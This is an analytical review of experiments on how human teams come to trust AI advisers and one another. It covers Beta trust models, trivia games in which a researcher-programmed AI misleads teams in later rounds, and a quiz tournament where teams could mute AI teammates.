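Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task, with four drones that flagged possible threats, and rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers used the drones' record, the other 38 people's ratings, and that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The researchers had modified the earlier models to leave out data on how people behaved, so the comparison doesn't show that the Beta model beats the original versions. The Beta model also needs regular new ratings from the person whose trust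 it predicts. Its error was 0.059 with a new rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25.

For most participants, the estimated sensitivity to failure was higher than the sensitivity to success. High expectations alone can make a failure change trust more than a success does, but Guo and Yang also estimated each person's starting trust. Their result therefore suggests that people weigh failures more heavily even after accounting for high expectations. However, the result is based on trust ratings, which may not match how accurate people believe the drone is. A participant might well believe that a drone is right 75% of the time but rate their trust at 0.50 because they consider 75% mediocre. The model would count that lower rating as extra sensitivity to failure.

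The model also didn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust broadly followed the model; "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did.

### Dividing trust among a team

Musaffar and colleagues extend the model to a team by calculating each player's trust in every member, including themselves, and dividing each value by the total so that the shares sum to 1. They let people's sensitivity to the AI differ from their sensitivity to other people.

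Suppose an AI has got eight questions right and two wrong, while the three people have each got five right and five wrong. If all the sensitivities are 1, average trust is 9/12 = 0.75 in the AI and 6/12 = 0.50 in each person. The AI's share is 0.75/(0.75 + 3 × 0.50) = 0.33. The AI then gets the next five questions wrong, while each person gets two of the five right. Trust in the AI falls to 9/17 and trust in each person to 8/17, so the AI's share falls to 0.27.

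| How much the AI's failures count | AI's share after 10 questions | AI's share after 15 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The same as its successes | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Three times as much | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Counting each of the AI's failures three times lowers its share even before the bad run, because it has already made two errors. The bad run then reduces its share by 0.10 instead of 0.06.

The model tends to produce fairly equal shares. With all sensitivities at 1, even an AI that is always right can get at most 0.40 of the influence on a team with three people who are right half the time. The log-odds formula would eventually give that AI nearly all the influence. An AI's share can also rise without any change in its own record, because its teammates do badly in a round.

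### Trust that passes between teammates

People can also learn about an AI from a teammate who has worked with it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, add this to the Beta model. When a teammate reports more trust in a machine than a person has, that person's tally of good experiences grows by

sensitivity to reports × trust in the teammate × difference between their trust in the machine.

Suppose a person has a tally of 6 good experiences and 6 bad ones with the machine, which gives a trust of 0.50. A teammate they trust at 0.80 reports a trust of 0.90 in the machine. With a sensitivity of 5, the good tally grows by 5 × 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 1.6, and trust rises to 7.6/13.6 = 0.56. A report of lower trust adds to the bad tally in the same way.

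Guo and colleagues tested a model of trust on 15 pairs of people searching for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, chosen at random, and then told their partner how much they trusted it. The model's errors were 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one when it included these reports, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 when it left them out.

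The full model had an advantage because it has two more adjustable numbers for each person and drone, and the researchers measured its error on the same ratings they used to fit it. The simpler model also can't change a person's trust in a drone they haven't just used. The experiment supports the idea that people respond to a partner's reports when they have to exchange them, but it doesn't show how well the full model would predict a new pair's ratings. Reports may matter less in a trivia team, where everyone sees the AI's answers.

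### A model with expertise and confidence

For the 31 trivia teams that divided chips among their human members, Askarisichani and colleagues built a model from the three tendencies they had found. Better players get more influence, confident players get more influence, and weaker players distribute theirs more evenly. Between one survey and the next, the share that person *i* gives to person *j* changes according to

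*M*ᵢⱼ(*t* + 1) = (1 − τ)*M*ᵢⱼ(*t*) + τ[*e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ + (1 − *e*ᵢ)/*n*].

Here *M*ᵢⱼ(*t*) is the share at survey *t*, *n* is the number of members, and τ sets the speed of change. The researchers set τ to 0.4, so people move 40% of the way from their old weights towards the mixture in square brackets. The mixture combines weights based on perceived expertise, *e*, with equal weights. The lower a person's own perceived expertise, the closer their mixture is to equal weights.

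The researchers calculated perceived expertise by multiplying each member's accuracy so far by the share of chips that member kept, then scaling the results to sum to 1. In the team whose members got 70%, 58%, 49% and 36% of questions right, perceived expertise would be 0.33, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.17 if they all kept the same number of chips. If the least accurate member kept 50 chips and the others kept 25 each, that member's perceived expertise would be 0.29, slightly above the most accurate member's 0.28.

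The model moves people towards nearly equal weights. When all four members keep the same number of chips, the weights in the best player's mixture range only from 0.22 for the weakest member to 0.28 for the best player. In the weakest player's mixture, the best player has a weight of 0.26.

Askarisichani and colleagues compared the model with simpler predictions and with a neural network, a program that learns a formula from examples. The table gives mean squared errors, where lower is better.

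| Prediction of a team's next influence matrix | Error |
|---|---|
| The first survey, unchanged | 0.0176 |
| Equal-weights rule | 0.0110 |
| Neural network using accuracy only | 0.0102 |
| The last survey, unchanged | 0.0073 |
| Model with expertise and confidence, using the last survey and accuracy | 0.0058 |
| Neural network, using the last survey and accuracy | 0.0058 |

If the error is an average over the cells of the matrix, 0.0110 means a typical prediction is off by about 10 chips out of 100, and 0.0058 means it is off by about 8.

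Predicting that the next survey will match the last one closes about 70% of the gap between the equal-weights rule and the best models. Members' accuracy helps much less. On its own, it reduced the error from 0.0110 to 0.0102, and adding it to a neural network that already had the last survey reduced the error only from 0.0059 to 0.0058.

The last survey may predict the next one so well partly because the chips covered all past problems and so changed slowly. The same predictor could do much worse with points that players stake on one question at a time.

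Chat also helped when the neural network otherwise had only the first survey and members' accuracy. Adding the content and tone of messages and how quickly people replied to one another reduced its error from 0.0079 to 0.0069. Using the first survey itself as the prediction was less accurate than assuming equal weights, but the survey still helped the network. This is probably because people's first reports were roughly right about which teammates had more influence but exaggerated the differences between them.

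Askarisichani and colleagues found that their model became more accurate as they added each of the three tendencies. This supports the model as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that poor players in particular use flatter weights, because the term for this tendency flattens everyone's weights considerably, and people's weights were close to equal anyway. A better test would compare the model with one that flattened everyone's weights by the same amount.

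### Why equal weights were hard to beat

The Beta model did worse in the three-person teams with an AI. Musaffar and colleagues fitted their models to all but one team, predicted the influence matrices of the team left out, and repeated this for every team. The Beta model had a higher mean squared error than the equal-weights rule, which ignores the record.

Equal weights are hard to beat because predicting a difference that isn't there increases the error. If a model predicts a share of 0.33 instead of the equal share of 0.25, it is closer only if the real share is above 0.29. Over all the matrices, the Beta model could lose to equal weights only if players' points differed from 0.25, on average, by less than half as much as the model predicted.

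The players may still have used the record. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the model is too simple because it bases trust only on accuracy and leaves out cognitive biases. It also leaves out whether a player already knows the answer, and the record hardly matters to a player who does.

The model may also start from the wrong level of trust. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that players began with high expectations of the AI, but their version of the model sets initial trust in everyone, including the AI, at 0.50. Guo and Yang's original version estimates initial trust for each person, and they found that people generally began with a favourable view of the drones.

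The Beta model did predict the teams' cumulative scores slightly better than equal weights did. A model can predict the score correctly even if its influence matrix is wrong, because its errors can cancel out. If two members are right and a player gives them weights of 0.40 and 0.10, a model that predicts 0.10 and 0.40 still gets that player's contribution to the score exactly right.

Musaffar and colleagues' neural network, which is much smaller than the one for the 31 teams, had the lowest error on the matrices and followed the scores most closely. Its inputs were the round number, each member's average accuracy over the previous five rounds, and whether each member was right in the current round. Players staked their points before learning who was right, but the researchers used current-round correctness as a stand-in for confidence, reasoning that people who know an answer tend to be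 sure of it.

That is a sensible way to describe the players' choices afterwards, but the network can't forecast them before the correct answer is known. It is also hard to compare with the Beta model, which uses only accumulated successes and failures. The network may predict better because it can represent more complicated behaviour, or because its inputs show who is right in the current round, which is a good guide to where players put their points. Giving both models the same inputs would help separate these explanations.

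### How far back do players look?

Musaffar and colleagues found that varying the number of past rounds their network and the Beta model used, from 0 to 24, hardly changed either model's errors. They had chosen five rounds for the network partly because they expected limited working memory to make players favour recent results, and partly because shorter histories made the calculations faster. A player who remembers only the last few rounds should also react faster when an AI gets worse.

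The length of the window made little difference to how well the models predicted players' choices, so the result is weak evidence that players favour recent rounds. A short window should have predicted better if they did, and a long one if they counted every round equally. Even a window of zero, which uses no past record, made little difference. At zero, the average trust in the Beta model is the same for every member, which gives the equal-weights rule. The result therefore suggests that the record added little to these predictions.

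Players could still have weighted recent results heavily. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time for ten rounds and 35% for the next ten, while each person is right 45% of the time throughout. If players divide their points in proportion to accuracy, the AI's share should be 0.29 for players who count all 20 rounds and 0.21 for those who count only the last five. A model that used the wrong one of these windows would add about 0.007 to the squared error for that share. But if a player's points on the AI typically vary by 0.25 from question to question, that variation adds about 0.06, roughly nine times as much. With 25 teams, this variation could easily hide a real preference for recent rounds.

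Musaffar and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which divided points using the records of the same games. Its score was about the same whether it was given every earlier round or only the last three, and the researchers took this as a sign that it gives more weight to recent results, as they believe people do. But the similar scores show only that the older rounds didn't help the model back the right answer, not how much weight it gave them. Adding the players' chat raised its score noticeably, presumably because the messages hinted at who knew the answer to the current question.

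A better test of memory would keep the number of errors the same and change when they occur. In the Beta model, five failures in a row and five spread over the game leave trust at the same level by the end. But *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that failures close together damaged trust among AI agents more than the same number spread out. It measured trust by how rarely an agent chose to pay to check a teammate's work. If people react the same way, a model that only counts successes and failures can't describe them, however well its sensitivities are fitted.

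## Do teams with an AI learn which human teammates are good?

In the 25-round trivia experiment, teams moved their points away from the AI's answers but showed no clear sign of learning which of their three human players was best. Musaffar and colleagues tracked the points each team put on its best and worst players' answers, as they did for the AI. A team that was learning should have put more points on the best player's answers as the game went on, and fewer on the worst player's.

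| Points on the option chosen by | 13-team version | 12-team version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Clear fall | Weak fall |
| The best player | Weak rise | Weak fall |
| The worst player | Weak fall | Weak rise |

Both human trends ran in the right direction in the 13 teams but in the wrong direction in the 12 teams. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that teams "do not learn to trust their best player or to distrust their worst player". Weak trends can't establish this, because slow learning in a dozen teams would look much the same as no learning.

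A trend also measures only change. If a team worked out from the chat in the first few rounds who knew the most and kept backing that person, the best player's line would be high but flat.

### Were the players different enough to tell apart?

Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the players may have been too similar in accuracy to tell apart easily. By the two-standard-error rule, 25 questions are just enough to separate a player who is right 58% of the time from one who is right 31% of the time, and many groups of three students will have a smaller gap.

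If three players each have a 44% chance of answering a question correctly and err independently, luck alone will put the best of them about 17 percentage points ahead of the worst, on average, after 25 questions. So if the researchers picked out the best and worst players by their records in the game, some of those players may have differed very little in what they knew, and their teams would have been right to give them equal points.

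The teams also made learning harder by choosing hard questions about half the time. Players got only 35% of those right, which is what a person would score, on average, by knowing 13% of the answers and guessing the rest from four options. If players did this, more than 60% of their correct answers to hard questions were lucky guesses, which gave teammates little information about who knew more.

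Even a team that learned from every result might not have shown clear signs of learning. Suppose the three players are right 55%, 45% and 35% of the time, while the AI is right 75% of the time for ten rounds and 35% afterwards. If people divide trust according to the Beta model, with all sensitivities at 1, the average shares of trust will be roughly as follows.

| Share of influence | At the start | After 10 rounds | After 25 rounds |
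|---|---|---|---|
| Best player | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Worst player | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| AI | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The best player's share rises by only 0.04 over the game. If a team's points on one player's option typically vary by 0.25 from round to round, the standard error of that rise is about 0.05 with 12 teams, so the experiment would usually fail to detect this much learning.

The worst player's share also rises slightly after round 10, even though the team has ranked everyone correctly, because some of the influence the AI loses goes to them. A small rise for the worst player is therefore poor evidence that a team has misjudged its members.

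On the same assumption about variation, points on the AI's answer would have to fall by more than 0.15 to produce a trend as clear as the one in the 13 teams. So the teams probably reacted much more to the AI than to one another. The experiment can't show whether their opinions of one another stayed the same or changed by a few points.

If similarity in skill was the main obstacle, teams with a large gap between their best and worst players should have learned more than teams with a small gap. Musaffar and colleagues report averages over all the teams in each version, which would hide such a difference.

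### Points on an answer rather than a person

Each player's trend counts all the points placed on the option that player chose, even points given to other members, so the best player's trend depends partly on what the team thinks of the AI.

Suppose the best player chooses the same option as the AI half the time. When they disagree, the best player's option gets half of the points that don't go to the AI's option. If points on the AI's option fall from 60 to 44 out of 100, the average for the best player's option falls from 40 to 36. This drop can happen without anyone thinking less of the best player, and it cancels the 4-point rise that the Beta model gave.

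This overlap can't easily explain the whole pattern. If it were the main cause, the best player's line should have fallen most in the teams where the AI's line fell most. But in the 13 teams, the AI's line clearly fell while the best player's rose. The overlap could still be responsible if the best player and the AI agreed less often in those teams than in the other 12.

The measure also counts points from people who already know the answer. The best player is right more often, so that player's options get more of these points from the first round onwards. Comparing the average points on the best and worst players' options would therefore make a team look better at recognising expertise than it is. Looking at changes over time avoids most of this problem, but the teams' choice of questions can then affect the result, because a run of easier questions can raise the points on everyone's answers.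 Players got 55% of easy questions right in the first ten rounds and 68% in the last 15.

The averages also seem to include the points that players put on their own answers. If a team's best player always puts all their points on their own answer, a third of the points used to calculate that player's line will never change, whatever the two teammates learn.

A better measure would be how the third player divides points between the best and worst players' answers, using only rounds in which those two disagree. With four options and accuracies of 55% and 35%, they should disagree in about 18 of the 25 rounds if their errors are independent. The third player's confidence rating would help identify the rounds in which that player was guessing and so had to rely on teammates.

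### When the AI repeats a good player's mistake

During the last 15 rounds, when the AI was going to mislead the team, it gave the same answer as the player with the best record so far, provided that player was wrong. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that this may have weakened the best player's influence and so increased the worst player's.

At first, the AI and the best player would rarely have chosen the same wrong answer. If each question has four options, the AI is right 75% of the time and the best player 55%, and they err independently, this will happen in about 4% of rounds. Once the AI starts copying the best player's mistakes, it could happen in up to 45% of rounds, or about seven of the last 15.

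The best player had already given the wrong answer alone, so the copying doesn't change that player's record. Teammates who only count correct answers should think no less of the player because of it. But the team will probably lose more points on the mistake. When an AI with a good record agrees with the team's best player, the others are likely to put more points on that answer, and they may remember the loss. If the team already suspects the AI, teammates may also think less of whoever it agrees with.

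In that case, the best player should have lost influence only after round 10, when the copying began. The unofficial summary of the 2026 paper by Musaffar and colleagues reports that trust in the best player fell during the first ten rounds, while trust in the AI rose. If the summary is accurate, copying can't have started the decline. A simpler explanation is that the AI was doing well, and any points it gained had to reduce someone's share.

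In the version with 12 teams, the best player lost points afterwards and the worst player gained them, which is what copying should cause. The opposite happened in the version with 13 teams, even though the AI used the same rule to choose wrong answers. But the versions differed in how the AI decided when to mislead the team, so it may have copied the best player more often in one than in the other.

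The recorded games should let researchers test directly whether the AI's agreement damages a player's standing. If it does, teammates should have taken more points away from the best player after mistakes that player shared with the AI than after mistakes the player made alone.

### Are people reluctant to rank one another?

Players may have known which teammates were good and still kept their points fairly even to avoid offending anyone. They had no such worry about the AI, so politeness would explain why they turned against it without changing how they treated one another. Politeness would also fit the equality bias in Mahmoodi's pairs.

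The trivia game made it easier to favor one teammate over another, though. Players staked points on answers to a particular question, so they could move points to the best player's answer without announcing that another teammate was bad at trivia. Doing so also raised the team's expected score, which benefited the teammate whose answer received fewer points.

The language models that staked points on the same games provide a rough comparison, since they had no friendships to protect. Musaffar and colleagues found that over the 25 rounds, three of the four models scored slightly lower than the human teams, while DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher. These small differences are weak evidence that the students didn't lose many points by being polite. The models had the same record and chat as the students but couldn't see the questions, so the students' knowledge may have made up for points they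 lost through politeness.

Another possibility is that people judge their human colleagues without checking what they say. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work for *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*. The interviewees valued the AI's abilities but felt they had to verify its facts. They didn't feel the same need with colleagues, especially senior ones. One interviewee readily accepted what a supervisor said because the supervisor was "much, much smarter".

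People who check an AI's work but not their colleagues' will mostly discover the AI's mistakes. They may then overestimate how reliable their colleagues are and be unable to tell the good ones from the bad. However, these interviews are about trust at work and don't compare that trust with the colleagues' accuracy. The trivia players were also in a different position, because they saw the correct answer in every round and had no senior colleague to defer to.

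Researchers could test whether politeness matters by having some players stake their points in secret and others in view of the whole team. If players are reluctant to rank one another openly, the secret stakes should favour the best player more. Researchers could also privately ask players to estimate everyone's accuracy. A player who ranks everyone correctly but splits the points evenly has learned who is good and chosen not to act on it.

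### Does an AI draw attention away from teammates?

An AI might also make people worse at judging one another by taking up their attention. A player who spends the discussion deciding whether to believe the AI may not notice which teammate was right. In ordinary work, people may ask an AI instead of a teammate, and so not find out whether the teammate could have answered. The people Meske and colleagues interviewed often asked an AI before they asked another person, and 11 of the 14 used one daily or almost daily.

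If attention was the problem in the trivia game, teams should have become better at judging one another once they lost interest in the AI. The results fit this explanation, but only weakly. The 13 teams, which clearly turned away from the AI, trended toward judging one another better, while the 12 teams, which turned away less clearly, trended toward judging one another worse. Both trends are so weak that their directions could easily be due to chance.

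*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments that provide the most detailed evidence that an AI changes how people interact. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to write warmly for some participants and formally for others. Each person then talked about the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

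People reused some of the chatbot's words in the conversation. Each time they spoke, they used an average of 3.00 words that their own chatbot had used, compared with 2.79 that appeared in the chatbot text of a random participant from the other group (p = 0.0185). Much of the overlap therefore came from the task itself, and the chatbot's style added about one word for every five times a person spoke. The increase was 16% in a model that controlled for how much people said, with a margin of error from about 1% to 36%.

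In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams of three or four worked on a puzzle for 40 minutes by video call. They had to use the symbols and gems on treasure chests to work out what made a chest cursed. Every five to seven minutes, an AI "Puzzle Master" played a recorded clue. Its voice was either human or robotic and its clues were either helpful or unhelpful, giving four conditions with five teams in each.

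After the AI used a term for one of the main parts of the puzzle, the teams' use of that term rose by about 6 percentage points more than their use of its other terms. The increase was 15 points when the AI was helpful and had a human voice, and about zero when it was unhelpful and had a robotic voice. One team with an unhelpful AI had called the gems "diamonds" seven times. After the AI said "gems", the team used that word in all eight of its references to them before the next clue.

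Teams also discussed a part of the puzzle more right after the AI had mentioned it (p < 0.001). They did so even though participants rated the unhelpful AI as significantly less trustworthy, and 77% of all participants said they didn't see the AI as part of their team.

That is some evidence that an AI occupies a team's attention, but Riedl and colleagues measured attention to topics rather than to people. Teammates might even learn who knows about a new topic when it comes up. Every team had an AI, so the experiment can't show whether teams without one would have paid more attention to one another.

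The researchers also did not measure what members thought of each other's skill. Their questionnaire asked about trust in the AI, whether the AI belonged to the team, and whether the team knew how to approach its tasks. They used the answers about approaching tasks to measure how closely members agreed. They report that this agreement differed across the four conditions, with F(3, 65) = 5.5 and p = 0.041, but an F of that size would give a p of about 0.002. The test also seems to treat the 69 people as independent, although they worked in only 20 teams. Even a sound result would not show whether members knew who was skilled, because a team can agree on its strategy and still be wrong about who is best at carrying it out.

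A more recent paper by Nia Nixon and colleagues, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), also studies small teams making decisions. It examines whether people communicate with one another differently once an AI joins as a teammate (Graffius, 2026, *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*). If they do, they may also have fewer chances to show one another what they know. To find out whether they misjudge one another as a result, researchers would have to compare members' ratings of each other with how accurate each member actually was, in teams with and without an AI.

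### Can distrust of an AI spread to people?

Guo's drone experiment and *You, Me, and the AI* suggest that people's trust in a machine can depend on what their teammates think of it. Whether distrust of a machine spreads to the people around it is a separate question.

People who discount answers from AIs could also discount human answers by mistake if they don't know which of their teammates are AIs. In the groups that Yan and colleagues studied, where every member had a human name, participants correctly identified AI teammates 30.8% of the time and mistook human teammates for AIs 27.6% of the time. If a person has equal numbers of human and AI teammates, these rates imply that 47% of the teammates they label as AIs will be people.

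This can't have happened in the trivia game, because the players knew which answer came from the AI. But distrust of the AI could have spread to a player who often agreed with it. That would be reasonable if the player had copied the AI, as Player 3 did, but unfair if the player had reached the same answer alone. The teams could tell these cases apart, because everyone had answered before seeing the AI's answer.

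A bad AI may also bring people closer together. In the puzzle experiment, Riedl and colleagues took pronouns such as "we" as a sign of how united the teams felt, and found the strongest unity in teams whose AI was unhelpful and sounded robotic. When the unhelpful AI had a human voice, people rarely said "we". The researchers think a robotic voice made it easier for teams to treat the AI as an outsider and unite against it. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were five teams per condition and people can say "we" often for other reasons.

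If trivia teams reacted this way, they may have moved points from the AI to their human teammates without considering which teammates deserved them. The worst player would then have gained points along with the best, and the team would have come to rely less on the AI without getting better at recognising expertise.

### Why did the 31 other teams seem to do better?

In the 31 trivia teams that divided chips among their members, better players did get somewhat more influence. That experiment differed from the one with the misleading AI in several ways that could have made it easier for teams to recognize their better players, or for researchers to detect that they did.

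| | 31 teams | 25 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 45 | 25 |
| Members who received influence | Four people | Three people and an AI |
| When the AI answered | After the discussion, if the team paid for it | Before the discussion, in every round |
| What members rated | How much each person had influenced them so far | Which answers to back on the current question |
| How often | Every five questions | Every round |
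| Sign of recognition | Correlation between accuracy and influence | Rise for the best player, fall for the worst |

The longer game gave members of the 31 teams more evidence about one another, and the chips made them think about people and not just about one answer. These teams also had no AI that copied the best player's mistakes or took a share of the chips. Any of these differences could explain the result, and comparing the two experiments can't show which one matters.

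The results may also conflict less than they seem. In the regression for the 31 teams, a player who is right 20 percentage points more often than a teammate gets only about four more chips out of 100. That tendency is real when averaged over more than a hundred people, but too small to show up reliably in 12 or 13 teams.

Influence in the 31 teams also changed little after the first 20 questions. If people form an early opinion of one another and then keep it, the better players will have more influence than the worse ones for most of the game, and the influence of both will stay nearly constant. This could produce the correlation of 0.35 in the 31 teams, and the 25 teams could have had such a correlation too. To check, researchers could calculate it for the 25 teams using only the points that players gave to their two human teammates. Those points would still depend partly on who had the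 right answer in each round, so the fairest comparison would use the same chip survey for both kinds of team.

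## Can a team learn which of several AIs to follow?

Teams seem to find it easier to learn which AIs are good than which of their own members are. The best evidence comes from the quiz tournament in which teams could mute their AI teammates. Gor and colleagues held it twice in June 2025, once in person and once online, with 23 experienced players in nine teams.

Before each round, every team drafted two AIs from a pool of eight. The AIs had nicknames such as Magicarp and RodeRunner, and at first the players knew nothing else about them. The lowest-scoring team usually picked first, and two teams could not take the same AI into a match against each other. (Gor and colleagues count 16 AI agents, apparently because each of the eight systems used one agent for the buzzer and another for team discussion.)

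Entrants in an open competition had built the systems on models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The systems' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%. Current models would probably do better.

Each of the 24 matches had 20 buzzer questions. A team that answered one correctly then received a three-part bonus question. For each part, the players agreed on an answer before seeing anything from their AIs. The screen then showed both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and the players chose a final answer.

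The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Picking one of their two AIs at random would have given the right answer 59.4% of the time. At least one AI was right on 77.6% of questions, so the teams did better than they would have by always picking the right AI and ignoring their own knowledge.

The same percentages imply that both AIs were right on 2 × 59.4 − 77.6 = 41.2% of questions. Exactly one was right on 36.4%, and on those questions it mattered which AI the team followed.

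### Which AIs did teams pick?

Draft picks are the clearest sign that teams learned which AIs were good, because teams made them before seeing the next questions. Gor and colleagues turned the picks into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and compared these with the points each AI earned. The rank correlation was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

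If ratings and points follow bell curves, the better of two randomly chosen AIs had the higher rating about 78% of the time in person and 70% online. The equivalent figure for the 31 trivia teams judging their human members was 61%. This comparison makes the quiz teams look slightly better than they were, because each AI's rating combines several teams' picks, which cancels out some individual mistakes.

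Gor and colleagues suggest that the in-person teams did better because they talked more about the AIs between matches. That may be true, but each tournament had only eight AIs, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

Teams also got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed. Their discernment rose from 27.1% in the early rounds to 75.0% in the later ones. The early figure is below the 50% expected by chance, which can happen if players reject both AIs and keep a wrong answer of their own.

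The size of the improvement is uncertain. Gor and colleagues also report that, overall, teams that did not know the answer trusted the right AI 83.3% of the time. That is above the whole range, so the two results probably cover different questions. The range may describe only the hardest questions, where the improvement was clearest. The rounds also had different themes. Only the more successful teams reached the later knockout matches, so some of the improvement may come from weaker teams dropping out.

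A team's discernment can improve without the team getting better at judging individual answers. Suppose one AI is right 70% of the time, the other is right 50% of the time, and they err independently. When exactly one of them is right, it will be the better AI 70% of the time, so a team could reach that level of discernment by always following the better AI.

### Muting too late and too early

Teams muted an AI mainly when its recent answers had been poor. They also muted AIs more on topics the AIs were weak on, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them unmuted on literature and military history. One AI buzzed in on a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI immediately.

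A correct buzz earned 10 points and a wrong early one cost 5, so an AI that is right with probability *p* earns an average of

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

points per buzz. Suppose the players would otherwise have got the question right 40% of the time, for an average of 4 points. The AI is then worth keeping only if it is right on more than 60% of its buzzes. The AIs in the tournament were right on about 71%, compared with 80% for the human players, so teams had reason to mute the weaker AIs but not the average one. (This leaves out the bonus question that a correct answer earns, as the researchers' own estimates do.)

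Gor and colleagues compared when teams muted an AI with the best possible moment to do so, worked out afterwards with full knowledge of the questions and of how the AI would behave. Teams muted later than that moment 73% of the time, earlier 18% of the time and at that moment 9% of the time. The early mutings came 9.8 questions too soon on average, about half a round.

This standard is harsh because the best time to mute an AI that is about to play badly is before its first mistake, when the team has no reason to mute it. A team that learns from errors will mute somewhat late, but here the delay did little harm. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and teams captured 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them.

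The early mutings are harder to excuse because muting lasted for the rest of the game. But Gor and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early. If 18% of mutings were 9.8 questions early and the rest were on time, the average would be only 1.8 questions early. Since 73% were late, the average must be later than that.

### What did players go by?

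One of the researchers, an experienced quiz player, watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams changed their answers. The table covers the 682 changes in which the team had a real choice and at least one correct answer was available.

| Reason for the choice | Share of changes | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs agreed | 55.0% | 100% |
| Players' own knowledge | 33.9% | 90.9% |
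| An AI's explanation | 4.4% | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 3.2% | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 1.9% | 69.2% |
| An AI's stated confidence | 1.6% | 54.5% |

Only about 13 of the changes were based on an AI's reputation, as when one player urged the team to "trust System 1, not System 7, bro". When the AIs disagreed, players relied on their own knowledge three-quarters of the time. Because they were mostly judging the answers themselves, the teams' improving discernment is weaker evidence than their draft picks that they had learned which AI was better. The coding may miss some use of reputation, though, since a team that already trusted one AI didn't need to mention it every time.

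The perfect score for agreement partly reflects how the researchers selected the cases. If both AIs gave the same wrong answer and the players had also been wrong, no correct answer was available, so the researchers left the case out. Both AIs were wrong on 22.4% of all questions. If they had always given the same wrong answer on those questions, they would have been right only 65% of the times they agreed. The true figure lies between 65% and 100%, depending on how often two wrong AIs gave the same answer.

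People may also put too much weight on agreement between sources that share information. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues model this error, which they call correlation neglect, for one person working with one AI.

Stated confidence seems to have been a poor guide, but the evidence is thin. According to the paper's main text, choices based on it were right 52.3% of the time, little better than chance. The 54.5% in the table comes from an appendix and is six correct choices out of 11, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 79%. A poor result would not be surprising, because different people built the systems and each system calculated its confidence in its own way, so 90% from one might mean the same as 70% from another.

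Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, but these features had little to do with whether the answer was right. An explanation that showed an understanding of what the question asked, as rated by GPT-4o, was a better sign of a correct answer. Citing specific clues as evidence was the one feature that both attracted players and went with correct answers. In one online match, Magicarp agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while another AI disagreed with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second AI's explanation because it cited the question's text, and they switched to its answer, which was right.

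### When one AI backs a wrong answer

Teams rarely failed to take a correct answer from an AI. This under-reliance was 3.9% overall, but 64.5% when one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

The 64.5% is based on 20 of 31 cases, so chance alone could have moved it by about 16 percentage points either way. Those 20 cases still make up about half of all under-reliance in the tournament. In 17 of them, the players had been confident in their first answer.

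But keeping an answer that one of two AIs supports is usually sensible. Based on the paper's counts, the players were right in at least 183 cases where one AI agreed with them and the other disagreed. A team that never changed its answer in these splits would have been right at least 183 times out of 214, or 86% of the time. The teams did better, changing their answer in 11 of the 31 cases where they were wrong and in at most three of the 183 or more where they were right. That looks more like good judgement than a bias, although the remaining errors are hard to catch.

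The low overall rate of under-reliance is also misleading, because in 820 of the 998 cases it covers, the players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, so they gave up little by accepting an AI's. When they were confident and wrong, the rate was 16.9%.

Some of the counts behind these rates don't fit together:

- The paper divides under-reliance by 998 cases in which the players were wrong and over-reliance by 666 in which they were right. These add up to 1,664, but there were only 1,440 decisions.
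- The 682 changed answers in the table of reasons exceed the roughly 450 that the paper lists in its summary of the data.
- The main text puts over-reliance above 10% when both AIs agree on a wrong answer. The detailed figures put it at zero when the AIs agree, and at 12.9% when neither AI supports the players' correct answer, which is about eight cases out of 62.

The broad pattern probably holds despite these discrepancies, because teams gained far more from the AIs than they lost to them. Small differences between the rates are less reliable.

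### When a team has to pay to hear an AI

The quiz teams saw both of their AIs' answers on every bonus question. A team that sees only the answers it pays for has much less to learn from. *Modeling Human-AI Team Decision Making* (Ye, Bullo and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a trivia game like the one with chips. Groups could pay to consult four AIs with fixed accuracies of between 60% and 90%, and members rated the AIs every five questions.

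In their 2022 review, Askarisichani and colleagues report that groups avoided risk and did not explore the AIs enough to find out how good they were. Members judged one another accurately but had trouble judging the AIs. When a group consulted an AI, it relied too much on the answer and had difficulty weighing a wrong answer from the AI against a right one from a teammate.

"Accurately" is a strong word for a correlation of only 0.35 between expertise and influence in the trivia teams. Still, the result is roughly the reverse of what Musaffar's teams did, and this may be because people could see different information. In Ye's game, every member's answer appeared on every question, while an AI's answer appeared only when the group bought it.

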